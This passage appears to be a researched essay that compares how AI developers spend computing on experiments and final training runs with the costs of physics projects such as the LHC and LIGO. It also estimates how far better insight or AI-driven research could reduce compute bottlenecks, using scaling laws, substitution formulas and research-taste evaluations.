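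The language models behind products such as ChatGPT are large sets of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers run experiments to decide how large to make the model, how to arrange its parts, what data to train it on and how to adjust the parameters.

### How developers divide their computing

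Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on rented computing in 2024. About $5 billion went on research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. Documents shown to investors listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years at $1 billion each, which brought the R&D total to $5 billion. Assuming three years would raise it to $6 billion.

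Only about a tenth of that money paid for the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs | Implied cost of those runs |
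|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

These shares are rough. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's training cost is an estimate for a single video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

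More recent figures separate computing for R&D from computing for inference, but do not show how much of the R&D was experiments. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The company has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of around $17 billion, with a little over $8 billion for R&D, which is close to the $9 billion that Epoch AI took from earlier projections. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports a much larger R&D figure for 2025, $19.18 billion, from OpenAI's accounts, but R&D spending in company accounts normally includes salaries and other costs as well as computing.

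Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved towards research. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing gives newer totals, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses to estimate the split below.

| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
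|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent in those six months is more than the LHC and its detectors cost to build, without adjusting for inflation. Anthropic's total computing bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

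If final runs still took about a tenth of the R&D money, Anthropic would have spent some $5.3 billion on everything else in the first half of 2026. That figure is a guess, and it covers more than experiments because Anthropic's staff also use Claude for their work. Epoch finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), valued at public prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. AI companies are therefore starting to use computing power for some of their research labour, which makes the cost of computing for experiments harder to separate from the cost of researchers.

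### One machine or many runs

An AI research budget can pay for a large number of separate experiments. A run that uses 1,000 chips for a week at $2 per chip-hour costs $336,000, so the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute outside its final training runs in 2024 would have paid for about 13,000 of them. Real experiments vary enormously in size, but the physicists' budgets did not pay for anything like that many. A failed AI run also wastes only its own computing time, whereas the LHC's 2008 fault held up every experiment on the ring.

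The final runs are more like the physics projects. Epoch estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million, most of what OpenAI spent on final runs that year. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion. Even so, a company of OpenAI's size can soon do several such runs at once. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and the chips used to train GPT-4.5 would have been 2 to 6 per cent of that total.

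The hardware is extremely expensive. Tom's Hardware adds up Anthropic's announced deals for chips and data centres to roughly $800 billion over ten years. But unlike a collider, which needs its whole ring to work at all, computing hardware is still useful in smaller amounts. A company with half as many chips can do half as many experiments, or the same ones in twice the time.

### Scaling laws

The closest thing in AI to a physicist's prediction is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They found that the loss fell smoothly as training compute C increased:

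loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Kaplan's group also estimated that extra compute is best used mostly to make the model larger.

Laws like this save money by replacing full-size trials with small ones. If a developer is choosing among five designs for a large model, training all five at full size takes five times the compute of the final run. Training each with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of that run's compute, and extrapolating, takes 5 × 0.111 = 0.56 final runs. Adding the final run brings the total to 1.56, a saving of nearly 70 per cent. Developers can also extrapolate from much smaller runs. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's loss accurately from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute.

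Kaplan's advice on model size turned out to be wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model reads in training, D, should grow at the same rate. Training compute C is about 6ND, so each should grow as the square root of C. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 5.4 times as large trained on 1.9 times as much text, while Hoffmann's makes both 3.2 times as large.

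DeepMind tested its rule on a full-size model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The two took similar amounts of compute, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. Companies that followed the earlier rule had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

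The newer rule has mostly held up, after some corrections. In 2024 Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's group counted parameters and to the small size of its models. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that one of Hoffmann's three estimates did not fit the underlying data, but when they redid it, it agreed with the other two. Developers have since moved away from the rule because it minimises the cost of training but leaves out the cost of serving users. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many companies train them on far more text than Hoffmann's roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

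Kaplan and Hoffmann found their laws by fitting curves to experiments, whereas physicists calculate the waveform of a merging pair of black holes from Einstein's equations without having seen one. A fitted law is reliable only for the kind of training that produced the data. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, needed separate laws, and Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours in 2025 to work out how to predict its results. The pre-training laws also could not show whether a larger run was the best use of the money. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, probably because further training of an existing model offered larger gains.

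Another limitation of scaling laws is that they predict loss, which is an average over a great deal of text, while users care about particular abilities. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's score on one programming test from much smaller models, but its report describes other abilities as hard to predict. On one reasoning task, models got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Scaling laws therefore give AI researchers less guidance than general relativity gave LIGO's scientists, who had a prediction of the whole signal.

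### Carrying training settings from small models to large ones

One part of training, the choice of learning rate, does have a theory derived from mathematics. The learning rate sets how far each parameter moves at every step. Training breaks down if the rate is too high and wastes compute if it is too low. The best value usually depends on the model's size, so developers had to guess or run an expensive search at full size.

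In a layer of width n, each output is a sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a parameter. The parameters start out random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Training pushes the parameters in a consistent direction, so the changes add up and their effect grows as n. (Matched filtering relies on the same difference between signal and noise.) With Adam, the most common training method, each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step whatever the width, so the output changes by about

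η × n.

To keep that change the same in a wider model, the learning rate in the middle layers has to fall as 1/n. If a model 256 units wide trains best at a rate of 0.003, a model 32 times as wide (8,192 units) needs a rate of about 0.0001. Similar arguments determine the starting size of the parameters and the learning rates in the first and last layers. Under these rules, known as μP, the best settings for a small model should also be close to the best for a large one.

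Yang, Hu, Babuschkin and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, reported saving a lot of computing by tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used only 7 per cent as much computing as training it. They also tuned a 13-million-parameter model and used its settings to outperform the published 350-million-parameter version of BERT, an older language model. That tuning used as much computing in total as training the larger model once. Both comparisons are with models that other people had trained, so they show that the method beat normal practice but give less direct evidence of how close it came to the best possible settings.

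Later tests were mostly favourable. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) tested models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that the rules predicted a nearly optimal learning rate in most setups. Yang and others have since extended the theory from wider models to deeper ones. Meta reported in 2025 that it had developed a related technique for its Llama 4 models, and that the technique's settings also carried over between different amounts of training data.

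The theory still covers only a small part of what developers have to decide. They can use it to adjust the learning rate for a larger model, but not to choose data or predict whether a new design will work. Settings that prevent a model from memorising its data do not reliably carry over to larger models under the theory either. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and often the only way to find out is to try it at several sizes. According to Epoch AI, this testing is one reason experiments take up most of AI companies' computing.

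Small tests are nevertheless a much better guide to large-scale results in AI than they were in the physics searches. A collider with a tenth of the LHC's energy would have made almost no Higgs bosons, and LIGO's original detectors ran for years without detecting a gravitational wave. A language model trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute performs poorly, but its loss still lies on the same curve as the loss of larger models.

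### Reusing the equipment

Chips are also easier to reuse than physics instruments. When a training run ends, the next experiment can start on the same hardware the same day, even if it studies something completely different. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move chips between research and serving customers. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may not be able to redirect computing that cloud companies use to sell their models.

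For rented chips, the marginal cost of an experiment is close to its full cost, since the hourly price normally has to cover the chips, the building and the electricity. The EHT's budget, by contrast, left out billions of dollars' worth of telescopes. But chips don't last as long as the physics instruments. Anthropic leases some of its hardware for five years, while the LHC still uses a tunnel that opened in 1989 for another collider.

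An AI experiment can also cost more than the rent on its chips. Anthropic reports that customers want more computing than it can supply. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion, or nearly $7 of revenue per dollar. Another dollar spent on serving would probably bring in less than that average, but a company short of computing gives up sales whenever it uses a chip for research. Astronomers who lend a telescope to the EHT give up valuable observing time for other projects, but they don't turn away paying customers.

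### What AI has done for the instruments

Physicists have also begun using AI, mostly to get more from equipment they have already paid for. LIGO has to steer its mirrors constantly, and the forces that hold them in place add noise. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) describes a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded low noise at the frequencies that matter. On the most demanding steering control at the Livingston detector, it reduced the added noise below the level set by the random impact of the laser's photons on the mirrors. Google DeepMind, which developed the method with LIGO scientists, reports that it cut the added noise by a factor of 30 to 100.

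Better control extends the detector's reach at 10 to 30 hertz, where heavy black holes merge and where neutron stars give early warning of a collision. If it extended LIGO's range by, for illustration, 10 per cent, LIGO would survey a third more space. Matching that by observing for longer would take four extra months a year, or about $16 million in operating costs. The published test covered only one control at one site, and other sources of noise remain in the 10 to 30 hertz band.

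Computer-designed detectors are much further from use. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 layouts that a program had found by adjusting simulated lasers, mirrors and other parts. In the simulations, many were more sensitive than a leading human design for a future LIGO upgrade. Nobody has built one, so they have not cut costs or extended any detector's reach. They could make the design stage cheaper, but most of the money goes on construction and operation.

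At the LHC, machine learning helps to decide which collisions to keep. Since 2024 CMS has used neural networks in the first stage of its trigger to flag unusual collisions. The networks learn what ordinary collisions look like and pick out those that do not fit, without a theory of what a new particle should do. This makes the trigger less likely to discard something nobody predicted, at little extra cost, but it has not yet led to a discovery. The clearest saving is in simulation, where ATLAS uses neural networks to imitate part of its detector because following every particle through a detailed model takes far more computing.

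### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The comparison holds for the largest training runs, where a developer does many small tests, commits a large sum to one run, and then finds out whether the predictions were right. It also holds for companies behind the leaders. Knowing the Higgs boson's mass in advance could have saved physicists much of their search, and Denain and Wu suggest that these companies can likewise skip much of the exploration by learning what has already worked. If so, they should use a larger share of their research computing for final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

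The comparison does not hold for the other 80 or 90 per cent of research computing. The physicists knew what they were looking for and paid for an instrument that could detect it. AI researchers mostly use experiments to find out which ideas are good, and they can usually start with ones that need little computing.

Spending on computing for AI research is more like the work on LIGO's noise than the search for gravitational waves. For decades, scientists tested mirrors, coatings, suspensions and lasers in laboratories and on a 40-metre prototype, then put the best of them into detectors a hundred times as long. They could predict from theory how much noise heat and the laser would cause, and they could test most of the parts separately. But they could study the unexplained noise of 2015 only on the full-size machine.

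## How much computing could better insight save AI research?

Better insight could probably let AI researchers reach the same results with much less computing, but nobody has measured how much less. Published estimates of the possible gain range from almost nothing to unlimited, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether new ideas need testing in large experiments that thinking cannot replace.

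### The case for thinking harder

The most ambitious claims for insight come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the book's companion website, they accept that experiments would slow down even a very fast thinker. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, making it only 2.5 times as fast, because choosing the goods still takes an hour.

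But they think a clever enough AI could shorten that last hour too. It might find the answer in data that already exist, or replace a slow test with a faster one that is just as reliable. It might run many unreliable tests at once that each use few resources, or use one messy experiment to study several questions and untangle the results afterwards. Failing that, it could build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

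The evidence comes from human projects. Engineers test software constantly because testing is cheap, whereas they plan a space probe for years and fill it with instruments they can control from Earth. People clearly think more when experiments cost more, but this doesn't show how much experimenting the extra thought replaces. The Human Genome Project gives some numbers. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion, but scientists kept improving their methods and finished two years early and $300 million under budget. That saved 13 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of the money, which is modest for an example chosen to show researchers overcoming their own bottlenecks. More impressively, they mapped most of the genome in the final two years.

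### What five AI researchers expected

People who run AI experiments were more cautious. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. This would multiply cognitive labour, the thinking that goes into research, by 900, while the computing available for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate.

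Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments at companies already wait in a queue for computing power. Another could list many things to improve, from the training data to the model's design, but expected every change to need a test.

| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time it would take with 900 times the labour | Speed-up | Gain from using smaller experiments |
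|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 | |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 | |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 | 15% to 20% |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 | |

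The last column covers only the experimental part of a project, and its estimates differ most. One researcher expected smaller experiments to save about 5 per cent of the time, while another expected them to make the work ten times as fast. Part of the difficulty is that some methods fail on small models but succeed on large ones. One interviewee suggested that training on human ratings, which helped GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested the method only on small models could have abandoned it.

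Five people, found through the interviewers' own contacts, are a very small sample. They also answered in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research on their own. The interviewers asked about more and faster copies of existing staff, so the answers do not directly address Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about minds better than any human's.

### A formula for the ceiling

Economists have a standard way to describe two inputs that can partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, it is

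Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the speed at which AI software improves, K is the computing available for experiments and L is cognitive labour. All three are measured relative to today, so each now equals 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing matters compared with labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how far the mix of inputs shifts when their relative price changes.

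Suppose computing stays at K = 1 and labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because a huge number raised to a negative power is tiny. The labour term disappears and leaves

Y = α^(1/ρ).

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5⁻⁵ = 2⁵ = 32, so unlimited thinking would make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

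| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 30 | none |

With ten times the labour, the choice of ρ hardly matters. It matters much more as labour increases further, and the ceiling can be very far off. At ρ = −0.2, it takes about 14,000 times today's labour to get halfway to the ceiling of 32. The interviewees' answers fit a wide range of values of ρ. A threefold speed-up from 900 times the labour corresponds to ρ of about −0.6 and a ceiling just above 3, while a 20-fold speed-up corresponds to about −0.07. These values are rough, because the interviewees were imagining several years of research with growing computing power.

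The ceiling also depends heavily on α. At ρ = −0.2, it is 412 if α is 0.3, but 6 if α is 0.7. For a company that divides its research budget sensibly, α should be close to the share it spends on computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If the remaining two-thirds counts as computing, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8.

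### Why estimates of ρ disagree

Most estimates of ρ come from other industries. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used one of these estimates, an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American factories, which is equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. They therefore argued that AI research would soon run short of computing. But factories are a poor guide to research laboratories, and economists chose them because the data exist.

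Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from AI companies themselves. They used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimises its costs, the formula above implies

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where w is the cost of a researcher and r is the price of computing. When computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company buys more computing per researcher, and σ measures how much more. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, a company with σ = 1 buys ten times as much per researcher, and one with σ = 0 does not change the mix at all.

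Their first calculation gave σ = 2.58, so ρ is about +0.6 and there is no ceiling. Their second used the number of large experiments instead of raw computing and gave σ of about zero. In that case, more thinking doesn't speed up research without more experiments, so the ceiling is 1, which is today's speed.

The same data can support both answers because chip-hours have become cheaper while large experiments have become more expensive. If the price of a chip-hour halves while the largest training run becomes five times as big, an experiment that uses 1 per cent as much computing as the largest run costs 2.5 times as much as before. Companies kept spending heavily on computing as these prices changed. If one counts chip-hours, they seem eager to replace people with a cheaper input, but if one counts large experiments, they seem to be spending more to keep up with rising costs.

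Both calculations are uncertain because companies do not publish how much computing they use for research or what they pay their researchers, so Whitfill and Wu had to estimate both from partial information. Cunningham's group, which includes Whitfill and Wu, now calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

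### Davidson's reasons for doubting the ceiling

Davidson accepts that computing could limit progress but expects the limit to come late. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but predicting the effect of abundant AI labour means extrapolating over several factors of ten. Those estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best.

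He also points out that estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. One explanation is that businesses need time to reorganise around a newly abundant input. Factories might take decades to do this, but he thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. In principle they could run an experiment without chips by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though he admits this would never be practical.

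Davidson's best argument is that research needs experiments, and computing is only the means of running them. If better algorithms halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. One objection is that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training run, which keeps growing. Davidson answers that the biggest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing over the past decade, so the world can run far fewer experiments near that size, yet progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which σ is zero, but weaker evidence against a partial bottleneck, because companies were also hiring rapidly in those years and getting better at learning from small runs.

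He also argues that a maximum speed below 10 is implausible, which would rule out any ρ below about −0.3. Here he comes close to assuming the answer, since people disagree about the maximum speed itself. He bases his view on conversations with AI researchers, but several of the five interviewees expected only about a threefold gain from 900 times the labour.

Finally, he notes that the formula describes a process that stalls if one input stalls, whereas AI might improve by several independent routes. Some, such as better software around an existing model, need little computing. Progress would stop only if every route were short of computing. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, defining it as software improvements equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute, made in under a year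 without extra hardware.

### Can AI models judge which experiments are worth running?

Researchers can learn more from the same computing power if they choose better experiments. They call this skill research taste, and it also includes interpreting the results correctly. Several groups have tried to measure it in AI models, and their findings differ widely.

*TASTE*, a 2026 study from Anthropic by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could tell good research proposals from bad ones. Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other. For each pair, each model tested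 had to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

| Who judged | Agreement with the chosen researcher |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% |
| Lowest-scoring models | about 41% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic), low effort | 48% |
| Fable 5, maximum effort | 60% |
| Other experienced researchers (estimate) | 77% |

Fable 5 was the only one of the 19 models to do better than chance, and only narrowly. Random guessing on 92 pairs would often score between 40 and 60 per cent. The models seemed to favour proposals for answering the given question, although the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the pairs where both proposals answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

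The 77 per cent is also an estimate. Baig et al. compared the chosen researcher's preferences with scores from colleagues who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time. One researcher also supplied about 40 per cent of the preferences that counted as correct. The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which would have worked, so it cannot show how much computing good judgement saves.

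An earlier test, from December 2025, used citations to measure the quality of papers. Its designers asked models which of 38 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning had gathered citations fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally poorly. This is weak evidence about current systems, because citations partly measure fashion and those models are now well behind the best.

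*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, such as choosing training data or improving a small language model. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The models under test could only design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI system, the same for everyone, wrote the code. For each problem, they took the best human attempt and compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score.

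Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning it matched the expert with less than half the computing. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Since December 2025 the best score has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results, ignoring the computing used, has doubled about every 15 months throughout.

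A score of 2.3 means reaching the expert's result in about 17 chip-hours instead of 40. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the 23 hours saved are worth less than $60. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, most of it for the AI models, so at this scale using the models cost more than the computing they saved. A run by a human expert cost far more, about $9,100. If the same work by the models could guide experiments on 1,000 chips, the saving would be worth almost $60,000, but the test does not show that the skill carries over to that scale.

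Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking saves more computing by making an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It needed about 28 per cent less computing for the same result, but the total cost per run rose by 53 per cent, and the measured saving in computing was small enough to be due to chance.

Predicting a result well enough makes the experiment unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A simple guess is that each score will match the last one. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of that guess and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90 per cent of it around October 2030.

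Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The best human attempts measured early how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment. Particle physicists use their five-sigma rule to handle the same problem of telling a real effect from chance variation.

All of these problems were small and came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the models' advantage roughly halved, though the drop could be due to chance. The test doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, and it provides little evidence about great leaps of insight. None of the 540 classified solutions contained a newly invented idea, and neither did any of the human ones. Most combined known methods.

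### Could the savings feed on themselves?

If better AI makes research more productive, and more productive research makes better AI, the gains could build on each other. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong that loop has to be before progress speeds up without any extra computing or staff. They multiply three numbers:

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1.

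They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last number at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that each point adds about 9 per cent. The product is then roughly 0.6, too low for self-sustaining acceleration, but they think the effect has been growing.

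The 9 per cent comes from self-reported gains, which are hard to interpret. It also describes the current mix of people, AI and computing. If computing became the bottleneck, better AI would help less and the figure would fall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for this but does not measure it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model of the same loop, leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future research.

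Jaffe and Sherburn used their measurements to extend Cunningham's formula so that it also accounts for AI getting more from each experiment. If AI did all the research, the loop would then be strong enough under most of Cunningham's assumptions. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the loop would be too weak whenever experiments took more than about 30 per cent. The calculation assumes that what models achieved on one chip carries over to a company's largest experiments.

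Companies are already devoting more computing to thinking. Cunningham's group quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently valued this above some other uses of those chips, but it has not published the starting share.

### The part that insight cannot shorten

The physics projects suggest a simpler limit. Suppose a share c of all the computing goes on runs that confirm an idea, and that insight cannot shorten these. The rest goes on exploration, which better insight makes g times as efficient. The total computing needed falls by a factor of

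1 / [c + (1 − c)/g].

The saving cannot exceed 1/c, however large g becomes. Similarly, no vehicle can make the shopping trip more than three times as fast, because the hour in the shop is a third of the trip.

| Share spent on confirming runs, c | Saving if exploration is 2.3 times as efficient | Saving if it is 10 times as efficient | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 9.2 | 100 |
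| 10% | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2 |

For the Higgs boson, the earlier estimates imply that ATLAS needed about 11 inverse femtobarns of data even with full knowledge of what to look for, and would have needed roughly 70 without any theory. That makes c about 16 per cent, so perfect insight could have reduced the data needed by at most a factor of 6.4. Existing theory achieved nearly all of that reduction, so better theorists could have saved almost nothing more unless they had found a different way to detect the boson.

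For AI, the nearest published figure is the share of research computing used for final training runs. The shares given earlier for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax imply limits of about 10, 8 and 4. But a final run is not quite the same as a confirming run, because developers also test promising ideas at large scale beforehand. If those tests are unavoidable, c is higher and the limit is lower.

A developer that already uses small tests well has less to gain from better insight. In the earlier example of choosing among five designs, the final run took 64 per cent of the total computing, so a researcher who could pick the best design without any trials would cut the total by only 36 per cent.

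Better insight can raise or lower c, the share of computing spent on confirming runs. If c starts at 10 per cent and exploration becomes ten times as efficient, confirming runs make up 53 per cent of the computing still needed, so each further improvement in exploration saves less. Insight can also shrink the confirming runs themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds a year. But developers have mostly used such gains to train better models, so their largest runs have kept growing.

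A developer can also test several ideas in one large run, so each idea needs less computing. But if the model performs worse than expected, it may be hard to tell which idea caused the problem. Developers can also accept weaker evidence than physicists announcing a new particle, because an AI company can correct a mistake in its next model.

### What the physics cases can tell us

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as their main example, and it partly supports them. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier, so existing data contained evidence that nobody had known how to use. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the wait for the 1919 eclipse did not hold science back. If Anyone Builds It puts that wait at eight years, but Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. The eight-year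 figure fits only if the wait began in 1911, when he first calculated how far the Sun bends starlight. That prediction was half the correct value, and a successful expedition in 1914 would have contradicted it. He corrected it through theory alone, which is evidence for the power of thought, but the error also shows that a good theorist's best prediction can be wrong.

Their example is also a success chosen in hindsight. Physicists had good reasons to expect proton decay too, and only experiments showed that the original theory was wrong. A much better thinker might have seen a flaw that they missed, but the history of physics includes no such thinker, so we can't use it to find out.

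Preparing for every possible answer was cheap in some cases and expensive in others. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that GPS satellites could run their clocks with or without Einstein's correction. The physicists who built the CMS detector also prepared for any likely Higgs mass, but this added requirements to a very expensive machine.

The physics fits well with the interviewees' view that experiments limit progress. With 900 times as many physicists, ATLAS and CMS would still have needed about as many collisions to reach five sigma, though the extra people might have written better analysis software or found faults sooner. The limit is probably weaker in AI, where small tests predict large-scale results much better than in physics.

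Davidson argues that progress needs only one route to work. The binary pulsar is a good precedent, because it gave physicists a cheap second route to gravitational waves. He also argues that people reorganise around whatever is abundant, much as the Event Horizon Telescope used faster electronics to make up for smaller dishes. That change took about ten years, partly because somebody had to build the electronics. AI researchers who only need to change software might move much faster.

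We cannot estimate ρ from the physics cases, because that would require comparing similar projects that used the same equipment but different amounts of thinking, and each of these experiments happened only once. The closest comparison is the test of LIGO's search programs on the same 2007 data, but it measured the value of one piece of theory for one kind of signal, and physicists had already spent decades developing that theory.
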